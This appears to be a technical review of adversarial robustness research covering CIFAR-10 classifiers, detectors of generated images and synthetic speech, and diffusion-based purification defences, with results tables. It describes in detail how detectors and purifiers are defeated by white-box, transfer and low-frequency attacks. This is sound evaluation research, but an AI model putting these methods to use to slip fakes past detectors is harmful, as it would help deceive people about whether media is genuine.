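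Longer training may provide part of the gain without the new term. With a million images, the term raised a mid-sized network's accuracy from 63.35% to 64.09%, but training twice as long without it gave 63.96%. The features do seem to matter. When the researchers took them from a network of the same design that had learned to classify noisy images instead of generating clean ones, accuracy fell to 62.62%, lower than with no extra term.

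The paper's ImageNet results are also more favorable to generated images than those of Gowal and colleagues. Without the new term, adding four million generated images raised the first network from 49.4% to 54.3% and the second from 51.6% to 54.9%. Both networks started from weights that another team had trained on a very large collection of images.

Robustness still lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* finds that robust classifiers are between 4.8 and 7.8 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than ordinary classifiers of the same design.

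### Are the generated images too much like the test images?

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Rethinking RobustBench* that generated images inflate these scores. They report that the generated sets contain images much more similar to the test images than the original training images are. The generated data helped most on the test images it matched most closely. Training on about 1% of the generated images, chosen for their similarity to the test set, gave roughly the same robustness as training on all of them. They conclude that the classifiers were in effect trained on near-duplicates of the test images.

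The generators learned only from the training set. If they had copied the test images, the similarity between generated and test images would be a serious flaw. Gowal and colleagues looked for the nearest neighbour of each of 10,000 images from their diffusion model, among equal numbers of training, test and other generated images. It was a training image in 29.3% of cases and a test image in 29.2%, so the generated images did not resemble one set more than the other. A good generator that produces many millions of small pictures will inevitably produce some that resemble any given test image, and it should do the same for a new photograph of the same kind. If it does, the similarity is part of how the method works, and the robustness would carry over to new photographs.

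The correlation has another possible explanation. A typical picture of a truck has many close matches among generated trucks and is also easier to classify, so it could gain more without any special benefit from near-duplicates.

The 1% result is more striking if the full set was small. If the full set had 50 million images, 1% is 500,000, and Wang and colleagues came within two points of their 50-million-image result with 500,000 images that weren't selected for similarity to the test set. If it had one million, 1% is 10,000, and matching the full set with so few would be remarkable, since Wang and colleagues gained only 1.3 points from 50,000 unselected images. Choosing images by their similarity to the test set also uses information that no developer would have about future inputs.

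Pan and colleagues' warning is more convincing for photographs unlike those in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10's training and test images come from the same collection, and a generator fitted to that collection may cover other pictures of frogs and trucks much less well. Testing the leading classifiers on newly collected photographs would show how much of their score depends on the similarity between the training and test images.

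### A predicted plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how far more images and larger networks could take this approach. They trained over 200 combinations of network and dataset, using generators of different quality, and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss on perturbed test images:

loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E.

N is the number of weights in the network and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E stays. What is new in their version is that B and E depend on image quality:

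B = B₀ · (1 + FID)^q and E = E₀ · (1 + FID)^p,

where the powers p and q come from the fit. Worse images therefore raise the lowest loss that any amount of data can reach. With an FID of 1.76, that of one of their best generators, E is 0.56. With perfect images and an FID of 0, it would be 0.48.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a given amount of computation between network size and number of images. With good images, the best network size grows roughly as the 0.48th power of the computation and the best number of images as the 0.52nd. With 100 times as much computation, the best network is therefore about nine times as large and is trained on about eleven times as many images. By this rule, the classifier of Wang and colleagues was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with less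 than a third as many weights on more images, and it scored 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the larger classifier.

That is good evidence for the formula within the range they tested, but the prediction that robust accuracy levels off near 90% goes far beyond that range. It assumes perfect generated images and unlimited computation, and it requires a further step to convert loss into accuracy. Even if the formula holds, the plateau is out of practical reach. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024, while their best classifier took a little over 10²¹. A better training method could change the formula's constants, so the plateau applies to this training method and not to every possible classifier.

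### Images that people mislabel too

The remaining 10% may not all be due to the classifier. The leading classifier got 2,629 of the 10,000 test images wrong, either before AutoAttack perturbed them or as a result. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labelled the perturbed versions of these. Averaging the three people's results, and assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, gives a human accuracy of 90.46%.

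This figure closely matches the predicted plateau, but it implies that the people labelled only about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly. They did about 25% better on the clean versions of the same images, so they would have mislabelled more than a tenth of them without the attack. The attack probably accounts for about 560 to 660 of their roughly 950 errors, or around 6% of the whole test set. The assumption about the other images works in the opposite direction, because people would surely have made some mistakes there too. With only three participants, all from the research team, the agreement with the scaling law could easily be a coincidence.

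Bartoldson and colleagues also classify each perturbed image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. For 39% of these, most of the people and the classifier chose the same wrong label, so the attack had apparently turned the picture into something else. Removing the invalid images raises the classifier's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

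The corrected score is useful for judging how far this classifier is from human performance, but harder to use for ranking classifiers. An attack on a robust classifier has to change what the picture appears to show, while an attack on a fragile one can succeed with a pattern that people ignore. Attacking a different classifier would therefore produce a different set of invalid images, and someone would have to check the attacked images by eye again.

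## How well do detectors of generated images resist perturbations?

A detector of generated images is a classifier with two labels, "real" and "generated". Someone might attack it to pass off a generated picture as a photograph or to discredit a genuine photograph. Unlike on CIFAR-10, the correct label stays the same at any perturbation budget, because a perturbation can change what a picture appears to show but not whether a camera or a model produced it.

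### Learned features and reconstruction errors

Developers train most detectors to tell real images from generated ones without specifying which traces to look for. CNNSpot, an influential early detector, is a convolutional network trained on photographs and the output of a single GAN. UnivFD leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only one layer on its features, which helps it recognise images from generators it has never seen.

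Reconstruction-based detectors rely on the assumption that a generator can reproduce its own images more accurately than photographs. AEROBLADE passes an image through the encoder and decoder of a latent diffusion model and measures how much it changes:

error(x) = d( x, dec(enc(x)) ),

where d is a learned measure of how different two images look. A low error suggests that the image came from that model. AEROBLADE needs no training, only a threshold. DIRE runs a diffusion model backwards from the image to noise and then forwards again, and trains a classifier on the pixel differences. LaRE² adds noise to the image's encoding in a single step and trains a classifier on the image together with the error in the predicted noise.

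### An attack that settles the question

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, tested these three detectors on images from four generators: the pixel-space model ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5, VQDM and FLUX. They tested each of the resulting 12 models on 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images. They used Auto-PGD with 100 steps, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and full access to the detector, including the reconstruction. Accuracy fell to nearly 0% for all 12 models, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

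One attack is enough here. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, which cannot be negative, so a result near 0% means that robust accuracy is also near 0%. Even if a second attack failed on every image, the first attack's perturbations would still work. Only a mistake in the test, such as perturbations that exceeded the budget, could overturn the result.

The result also holds for every larger budget, because an attacker doesn't have to use the whole budget. It doesn't hold for smaller budgets such as 1/255, where AEROBLADE still labelled about 20% of the images correctly after 100 attack steps. That figure is an upper bound, because a stronger attack could lower it.

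Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, looked more closely at small budgets. They tested AEROBLADE and two refinements of it, HFI and RDD, on 300 generated and 100 real images, and perturbed only the generated ones. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random generated image as more suspicious than a random real one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. At a budget of 3/255 or 4/255, AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or lower.

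In these tests, RDD was the most robust of the three detectors and AEROBLADE the least, but this ranking is less certain than the finding that all three fail. All three received the same perturbed images, and the stronger of the two attacks raised the plain reconstruction error, which is what AEROBLADE measures. HFI and RDD also compare that error with the error of a blurred or rotated copy. An attack on their full scores might remove the difference in robustness.

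An attacker can have white-box access to the most important part of a reconstruction-based detector even when the detector runs on someone else's server. Demchenko and colleagues point out that these detectors use the autoencoders of known generators, many of them public. Anyone who made an image with such a generator already has its autoencoder.

### Attackers without access

For detectors based on learned features, the attacker's knowledge matters more. An attacker who can't see the detector may perturb an image to fool a different one and hope the perturbation transfers. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) measured this for seven detectors at 16/255, twice the usual budget. The table gives the AUROC of three of them. Corvi is a convolutional network like CNNSpot, while UnivFD uses CLIP. The attack perturbed both real and generated images, so an AUROC of 0 means the attack completely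 reversed the detector's ranking.

| Perturbations computed on | CNNSpot | Corvi | UnivFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| CNNSpot | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Corvi | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| UnivFD | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| The six other detectors together | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

With full access to the detectors, PGD completely defeated all three. Without access, the attacker computed perturbations on another detector, and the result depended on which one. A tester who transferred perturbations only from UnivFD would have concluded that CNNSpot and Corvi were safe from attackers without access. Perturbations computed on six detectors at once worked on all three, and the attacker didn't need to know the target's design.

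Eddoubi and colleagues published images perturbed to fool all seven detectors, so that developers can test new ones quickly. The effect on nine other detectors varied widely. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.34, but another's fell only from 0.85 to 0.75. They call the test necessary but not sufficient. A detector that fails it is not robust at that perturbation budget, but one that passes may still fail against an attack designed for that detector. The choice of attack also matters, since at 8/255 PGD lowered the AUROC of unseen detectors by 71% on average, and an attack designed to transfer lowered it by 86%.

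An attack can succeed often with access to a detector and rarely without it. In Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2024), *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection*, one attack fooled CNNSpot on 97.8% of the images it had labelled correctly, but the same perturbations fooled seven other detectors on at most 3.0%. The paper's own attack, designed to transfer between detectors, succeeded on 99.6% of images with access and 50.5% without, averaged over two detectors and two datasets.

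They also found signs of gradient masking. With access to the detector, PGD succeeded on 93.1% of images, but only on 66.2% when it started from the original image instead of a random point nearby. For CNNSpot, they found that most gradient components were close to zero on the images that PGD had perturbed without a random start. A tester who left out the random start would have greatly overestimated the detectors' robustness.

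*Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) reports much more successful transfer. At 8/255, its strongest black-box attack reduced the average AUROC of four detectors from 87.5% to about 0%. All four had been trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two used CLIP and the other two were convolutional networks, so each detector closely resembled at least one other, which probably made transfer easier than in the tests by Diao and colleagues.

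Commercial detectors are a better test of how well an outside attacker could do, because their designs are secret. Mavali and colleagues lowered the AUROC of one of them, HIVE, from 98.9% to 76.6%. Eddoubi and colleagues tested only 50 generated images. HIVE recognised 60% of them before the attack and 44% after it, while Sightengine, another commercial detector, recognised 66% before and none after.

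Images on social media usually go through compression and resizing, which can weaken a perturbation. In the tests by Mavali and colleagues, heavy processing raised the average AUROC under the strongest attack from about 0% to 28.2%. But it also lowered the AUROC on unperturbed images to 66.6%, so it is a poor defence. According to *WildFakeToolBench* (2026), each of six recent detectors is vulnerable to at least one ordinary image-processing tool, even though nobody had tuned the tools to the detectors. Such tools can change an image by more than a small ℓ∞ budget allows, so robustness at 8/255 would not guarantee protection against them.

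### Which images does the detector get wrong?

Accuracy gives the same weight to labelling a photograph "generated" as to labelling a generated image "real", but someone who wants to pass off a generated image as real needs only the second error.

When Jiang and colleagues computed perturbations on one kind of reconstruction-based detector and tried them on another kind, average accuracy was between 49% and 52%. Random noise of the same maximum size did less harm in several cases, leaving DIRE with about 85% accuracy on FLUX images. Under the transferred attack, the detectors tended to give every image the same label rather than random labels, and so were right about half the time on a balanced test set.

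Jiang and colleagues showed detectors images of pure noise to see which label each one defaults to. AEROBLADE labelled them all "real", and the version of DIRE trained on ADM images labelled them all "generated". If transferred perturbations have the same effect as noise, AEROBLADE would miss every generated image and this version of DIRE would detect every one, though both would have 50% accuracy.

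Diao and colleagues report results separately for generated and real images for some detectors. Perturbations computed on CNNSpot fooled LGrad, another detector, on 86% of generated images and 15% of real ones. For UnivFD, the figures were 2% and 32%. This attack would therefore rarely help someone pass off a fake as real to UnivFD, but UnivFD was rather vulnerable to someone using it to discredit real photographs.

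Measuring accuracy separately on photographs and generated images can also explain an odd result. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) reports that a ResNet50 detector with 99.8% clean accuracy scored 44.7% under FGSM with a budget of 0.01, 48.2% at 0.03 and 50.9% at 0.05, although true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. The paper's recall figures imply that the detector recognised only about 7% of generated images at all three budgets, while its accuracy on photographs rose from 83% to 95%. FGSM's single step apparently fooled the detector less often on photographs as the step grew. At the largest budget the detector labelled nearly every image real, so its 51% accuracy was not the result of random guessing.

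### Detectors trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training has worked much less well for detectors than for the CIFAR-10 classifiers. Diao and colleagues trained CNNSpot this way and measured 50.6% accuracy on clean images and 49.9% under PGD. A detector that always gives the same answer would score 50% on both, so the small drop under attack doesn't show robustness. In one test, UnivFD adversarially trained with the TRADES loss had 95.5% accuracy on clean images but 0% under PGD.

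In Jiang and colleagues' tests, adversarial training appeared to succeed only for LaRE² in the FLUX test, where the detector labelled 98.1% of clean images correctly and 90.3% under Auto-PGD. With the other three generators, it scored only 23% to 39% under attack. Unlike the results near 0%, the 90.3% needs to be confirmed with a second attack, ideally one that doesn't use gradients. DIRE scored at most 3.4% after adversarial training. However, to save computation, the team perturbed the extracted features during training instead of the images, so full adversarial training might do better.

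Mavali and colleagues replaced the standard CLIP features with those from a version of CLIP trained to be robust. This raised the AUROC under their strongest transfer attack from 0% to 75.7%, though an attacker with access to the new detector could well lower it again. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026), which proposes a texture-based detector, explicitly limits its claims to processing, reconstruction and transfer attacks. Those claims can be correct even if the detector fails completely against an attacker with access to it.

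### Three attacks on audio detectors, and a fourth

Detectors of synthetic speech have similar weaknesses. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) proposes a defence that strongly purifies only suspicious recordings, since purification can also erase the faint traces of synthesis. The defence first purifies each recording lightly. If this changes the detector's score a lot, it purifies the recording strongly before the final decision.

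The table gives equal error rates in percent for two detectors. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a detector accepts the same share of fake recordings as it rejects of genuine ones. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better. Three of the attacks have full access to the detector but ignore the defence. The adaptive attack, which combines BPDA and EOT, takes the defence into account and has the same ℓ∞ budget as the first PGD attack. Quantisation, which rounds the values of the sound signal, is one of the simpler defences in the comparison.

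| Detector and defence | Clean | PGD, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, no defence | 1.2 | 61.9 | 49.4 | 46.5 | 64.2 |
| AASIST, quantisation | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 16.7 |
| AASIST, selective purification | 1.8 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 25.0 |
| RawGAT-ST, no defence | 1.3 | 21.0 | 26.5 | 20.7 | 23.3 |
| RawGAT-ST, quantisation | 2.2 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
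| RawGAT-ST, selective purification | 1.7 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 13.3 |

Selective purification works very well against the first three attacks, with error rates of 5% or less on both detectors. On a third detector, Res-TSSDNet, it left error rates of 16% to 21%. The agreement between the three attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because none of them takes the defence into account. Kayhan and Yan also tuned the defence against these same attacks, using separate recordings.

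The adaptive attack raised the error rate from 4.3% to 25.0% on AASIST, and to 13.3% on RawGAT-ST. It did so largely by keeping the defence from flagging the perturbed recordings. The defence flagged only about a third of them, compared with over 90% of those perturbed by the other attacks. On AASIST, quantisation now did better than selective purification. This new ranking is uncertain because the adaptive test used only 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings, compared with 600 of each in the other tests, but the rise in the error rate on AASIST is far too large to be due to chance.

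The adaptive attack may have been too weak. To save computation, Kayhan and Yan limited it to 20 steps, averaging over eight random runs of the defence at each step. They had used 100 steps for the ordinary ℓ∞ attack on RawGAT-ST, even without a defence. They acknowledge that more steps or more averaging might raise the error rates further. They did not run the adaptive attack on Res-TSSDNet.

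## Do classifiers protected by a generative model survive stronger attacks?

The speech defence of Kayhan and Yan uses an idea applied earlier in image classification. The defender adds noise to an input and has a diffusion model remove it, hoping to remove any adversarial perturbation too. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They measured 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size at the time. Later teams attacked DiffPure with better gradients and lowered the estimate to about 42%.

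### How DiffPure works

DiffPure works with any existing classifier without retraining it. Like SDEdit, it adds noise to the image up to some step t* of the forward process and runs the reverse process from there, then passes the result to the classifier. The reverse process adds a little fresh noise at every step, so purifying the same image twice gives slightly different results.

For CIFAR-10, t* is step 100 of 1,000. At that step, the noise schedule described earlier multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by up to 0.063, which the multiplication reduces to 0.059. This is less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, so the noise seems large enough to mask the perturbation.

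The noise alone doesn't hide the perturbation as a whole, even though the noise is typically larger than the change in any single value. If all 3,072 values change by 0.059, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 3.3. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 in every direction, so the perturbation is about ten times as large as the noise along its own direction. The defense therefore depends on how the denoiser reacts to that particular pattern, and an attacker can search for patterns to which it reacts badly.

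Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise never moves the distributions of clean and perturbed images further apart. The theorem doesn't establish how close they are by step 100, so it doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy. Adding noise until the distributions are indistinguishable would erase the image's content. Even moving t* from step 75 to step 100 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%.

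### Four ways to compute the gradient

To attack DiffPure with PGD, a tester needs the gradient of the loss through the classifier and the whole reverse process, which runs the denoiser up to 100 times. Standard software stores every intermediate result, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes. Purification is also random, so EOT has to average the gradient over many purifications at every attack step, which multiplies the work. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), AutoAttack fails against these defences because of the memory use, the randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode across the denoising steps.

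BPDA is the simplest way around the memory limit. As in the attack on Defense-GAN, the attacker treats the purifier's derivative as 1. This requires no gradient through the denoiser, so the attack doesn't account for how a perturbation changes the denoiser's output.

Nie and colleagues computed the gradient with the adjoint method. The reverse process is a differential equation that a computer solves in small steps. The adjoint method obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation in the opposite direction, which avoids storing the steps in between. The gradient is approximate because both solutions contain numerical errors.

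Lee and Kim proposed computing an ordinary gradient through a shorter surrogate chain. A diffusion model can remove a given amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones, so the attacker can use few enough steps, for example five, to fit the computation into memory. The result is the exact gradient of the short chain, which approximates the gradient of the real one.

The fourth method, checkpointing, gives the exact gradient of the real chain. The attacker runs the purifier once and saves only the image and the random noise at each step. Working backwards, the attacker then repeats one step at a time with the same noise and applies the chain rule:

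∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂xₜ₋₁/∂xₜ.

The processor only has to hold the computation for one denoising step in memory at a time, but the attacker has to run every step twice.

An approximate gradient can make an attack change a pixel in the wrong direction. Suppose a pixel passes through three denoising steps with derivatives of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.9. Their product is −0.36, so raising the pixel lowers the output. BPDA replaces the product with 1, which has the wrong sign. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves the pixel the wrong way. A rough estimate of −0.1 would have been enough because its sign is correct.

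### DiffPure's accuracy under successive attacks

Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack with the adjoint method on 512 test images and averaged each gradient over 20 purifications. When they removed the randomness from the reverse process, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They concluded that randomness makes the defence more robust, but accuracy would also fall if the randomness had mainly disrupted the attack, so their own experiment already gave a reason to doubt the higher figure.

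Lee and Kim ran several attacks on DiffPure, also on 512 images. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, later used checkpointing on 510 images. All results in the table are for the same type of classifier on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Tested by | Attack | Gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 70.64% |
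| Lee and Kim | BPDA with EOT | Derivative of 1 | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Adjoint | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Surrogate chain | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Surrogate chain | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | Auto-PGD with EOT | Exact | 42.75% |

In Lee and Kim's tests, the estimated robust accuracy of one defence varied by 35 percentage points depending on the attack. Changing only how the gradient was computed, from the adjoint method to the surrogate chain, lowered accuracy under PGD by 28 points.

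AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, was 17 points weaker here than PGD, a single attack adapted to the defence. PGD ran for 200 steps and averaged over 20 purifications at each step, while AutoAttack's fixed settings come from tests on classifiers that make no random choices. RobustBench excludes randomised purifiers for this reason. However, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, ran AutoAttack with more accurate gradients and lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05% in only ten steps, so AutoAttack's loss functions may not be the problem.

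A weak attack can also lead developers to the wrong design. Guided purification, or GDMP, is a relative of DiffPure that keeps pulling the image towards the original input while it removes noise, so that the content survives. Lee and Kim compared two ways of measuring closeness to the input, squared error and structural similarity, with no guidance at all:

| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | PGD with EOT, surrogate chain |
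|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared error (GDMP) | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

All three versions are about equally robust under BPDA, so a developer who tested only with BPDA would choose the one guided by structural similarity for its high clean accuracy. The stronger attack fools that version on nearly every image. Guidance pulls the purified image towards the input, which contains the perturbation.

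The two teams also got opposite results when they combined purification with adversarial training. With the adjoint method, Nie and colleagues found that purifying the input made an adversarially trained classifier more robust. With the better gradient, Lee and Kim found that purification lowered such a classifier's robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

*ADBM* (2024), which proposes another purifier, objects that the surrogate chain still doesn't give the full gradient and that attacks on such defences need enough steps and random samples. Du and colleagues address both points by using exact gradients, 100 attack steps and 20 purifications per step. They report 42.75% robust accuracy, four points below Lee and Kim's estimate, but each figure has a sampling margin of about ±4 points and the teams drew different test images. Du and colleagues also ran the surrogate attack on their own 510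 images and got 50.59%. This suggests that using exact gradients lowers robust accuracy by about eight points, although clean accuracy was lower in the surrogate test (87% against 93%), apparently because the purifier took fewer steps.

The difference from the older methods is much too large to be due to sampling. Accuracy on the same 510 images was 86.08% under BPDA. On 60 images, accuracy was 91.67% under the adjoint method and 93.33% without any attack, a difference of one image.

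The largest drop was for a purifier that uses an energy-based model to score how natural an image looks, and changes the image in 1,500 small random steps to improve that score. Its developers had reported 54.9% under BPDA, but Du and colleagues measured 6.08% with exact gradients. They had retrained the model with a smoother activation function, because the original function blocks part of the gradient, so the 6.08% is for a slightly different model. BPDA still gave 49.8% on the retrained model.

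Exact gradients took 18 minutes per image and the surrogate chain took four. The adjoint method, the weakest of the three, took 23 minutes.

### Lucky draws

The failures so far all make a defence look too strong, but Du and colleagues also describe an error that exaggerates the strength of an attack. Many attack programs classify the image after every step and record a success at the first wrong label. Against a randomised defence, that label may be wrong mostly because of an unlucky purification rather than the perturbation.

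Suppose the defence labels an unperturbed image correctly 95% of the time. If an attack program only checks the label 100 times, there is a 99.4% probability that at least one label will be wrong, in which case the program will record a successful attack.

To prevent this, Du and colleagues save the final perturbed images and classify them again, averaging over 50 fresh purifications. They applied this check to the attack from *DiffAttack*, which had reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. With fresh purifications, the accuracy was 61.57%.

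Averaging over purifications can lower accuracy under attack as well as raise it. A perturbed image that gets the right label in 40% of purifications counts as correct in 40% of single-purification tests, but almost never after averaging over 50. Going from one purification to 50 lowered accuracy under the exact-gradient attack from 45.69% to 42.75% and raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33%.

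The threat model determines whether an attack that succeeds only by a lucky random draw should count. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that testing each perturbed image only once understates the risk, because a real attacker may submit the same image repeatedly. Kassis and colleagues agree, pointing out that nothing stops a spammer from retrying.

Suppose a single purification of a perturbed image leads to a wrong label with probability p. A defence that purifies once is right with probability 1 − p, which is 90% for p = 0.1. If the attacker gets N tries and needs only one success, the defence holds with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is 35% for p = 0.1 and N = 10. If the defender purifies N times and takes a majority vote, the defence is nearly always right when p is well below a half (almost 100% for the same p and N).

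Kassis and colleagues measured the last two for DiffPure with a larger classifier and 256 images. Accuracy was 17.19% when a single error among ten purifications counted as a success for the attacker, and 39.45% with a majority vote over the ten. They checked for success throughout the 100 attack steps, which gives the attacker up to 1,000 draws per image and makes the first figure very sensitive to luck. The majority vote is closer to what Du and colleagues measured, and the two results are similar despite the different classifiers and images.

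Kassis and colleagues also re-implemented the attacks from *DiffAttack* and *DiffHammer* with corrected gradients. Under the majority vote, the classifier's accuracy was 39.45% against the first and 38.28% against the second, both within three images of the result for the plain gradient attack. Against this defence, accurate gradients mattered much more than specially designed loss functions.

### Errors inside exact gradients

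Checkpointing is meant to compute the exact gradient, but a program can still get it wrong. Kassis and colleagues list several mistakes in earlier implementations. In some, rounding made the backward pass run the denoiser at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Others failed to reuse the same random noise, which matters for guided purifiers.

The most serious mistake concerns the guidance in MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software does not do by default. The program still runs without an error, but it leaves out the only path from the input to the loss. This omission accounted for almost all of MimicDiffusion's apparent robustness. The MimicDiffusion paper had reported 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10.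 With the missing path restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 purifications, which is lower than DiffPure's accuracy.

### A smoother perturbation

With the majority vote, DiffPure kept some accuracy at 8/255, so Kassis and colleagues tried a different kind of perturbation. PGD usually produces fine-grained patterns in which neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions. Their low-frequency attack passes the changes through a series of learned filters that blend each pixel with its neighbours, using separate weights for every pixel. It limits the perturbation with an LPIPS distance of 0.05 instead of an ℓ∞ budget. LPIPS uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two images look to a person.

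A rough calculation shows why smooth changes survive purification better. Suppose the attacker shifts every pixel in an 8-by-8 patch by the same 8/255. After DiffPure's first step, the shift is 0.059 and the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.32. Averaged over the 64 pixels, the shift is still 0.059, but the standard deviation of the noise falls to 0.04. A denoiser that estimates the patch's overall brightness will mostly treat the shift as part of the picture.

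On ImageNet, the low-frequency attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 0.00% with each of three classifiers, even under a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 2.73% and 3.13% with two classifiers. These results show that DiffPure fails under a limit that, like the ℓ∞ budget, keeps images looking nearly the same. They don't lower the estimate of about 42%, because the perturbations may exceed that budget.

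An attacker may not need access to the purifier either. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, computed perturbations against one diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps and tried them on eight others, including DiffPure, MimicDiffusion and JPEG compression. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet-style photographs, they succeeded on 80.4% of images on average. The average includes two simple blurring filters, and the classifier behind the purifiers was always the same, so the attacker knew part of the system. Still, the result counts against keeping the details of the purification process private, a remedy that Kassis and colleagues suggest for future work.

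### Who attacked the survivors?

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, report two defences that withstand the low-frequency attack. Both repeatedly adjust the input image instead of running the reverse process once. At each step, TARO adds noise to the current image at two strengths and denoises both copies. The heavily noised copy gives a coarse estimate u_c, which contains less of the perturbation but also less detail. The lightly noised copy gives a fine estimate u_f. The image then moves towards

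u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c),

where γ controls how much detail comes back. AAOpt, an earlier defence by the same team, adds a learned model of what perturbations look like, and TARO-2-AA combines the two.

Under the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10, DiffPure with a newer diffusion model scored 0.0%, AAOpt 85.41% and TARO-2-AA 90.10%. AAOpt's and TARO-2-AA's developers ran this test themselves, on 64 images. DiffPure's score shows that their attack works on an ordinary purifier, but it is little evidence that the attack works well on a defence that makes repeated adjustments in a loop, where gradients are harder to compute.

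Their own results show how much this can matter. The table compares two attacks at 8/255. The first uses an approximate gradient through the loop, and the second uses the full gradient but was run on only 128 images. Score-Opt-O is an older defence that also adjusts the image repeatedly.

| Defence | PGD with EOT, approximate gradient | AutoAttack with EOT, full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Score-Opt-O | 64.96% | 74.22% |
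| AAOpt | 85.12% | 85.54% |
| TARO-2 | 88.27% | 71.09% |
| TARO-2-AA | 86.91% | 87.50% |

Of the four defences, TARO-2 has the highest accuracy under the approximate-gradient attack and the lowest under the full-gradient attack. Its accuracy fell by 17 points, so the approximate gradient had greatly overstated its robustness. For the other three defences, accuracy stayed the same or rose under the full gradient, which should have been the stronger attack. With 128 images, the margins of error are between ±6 and ±8 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance, but the nine-point rise for Score-Opt-O suggests that the full-gradient attack searched badly there.

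Wesego and Rooshenas ran some useful checks. Perturbations made on DiffPure and transferred to TARO-2-AA were less successful than perturbations made directly on TARO-2-AA, as expected. They also removed a part of TARO that might have blocked gradients, and accuracy fell by only one or two points. But a test by another team would be much better evidence, because an accuracy of 87.50% would still be almost 14 points above the leading entry on RobustBench, and DiffPure and MimicDiffusion both lost far more than that when other people attacked them.

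### Is compression harder to attack?

Lossy compression discards details that people hardly notice, which may include an attacker's perturbation. Earlier defences based on JPEG failed once attackers could differentiate through the compression. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, argue that some newer methods are genuinely difficult to attack. These are neural networks, mostly similar to VAEs, that compress a picture and then fill in plausible detail. If the texture of a tree's leaves is lost, for example, the decoder invents a new one. Räber and colleagues call this realism and think it protects the classifier because the invented details cover up the perturbation and the result still looks like the photographs the classifier was trained on.

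The best test of this idea uses CRDR, a compression network with a setting for realism. The attack used exact gradients on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Without the attack, accuracy was 46.14% at low realism and 62.02% at high realism.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 8.86% |
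| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 6.46% |

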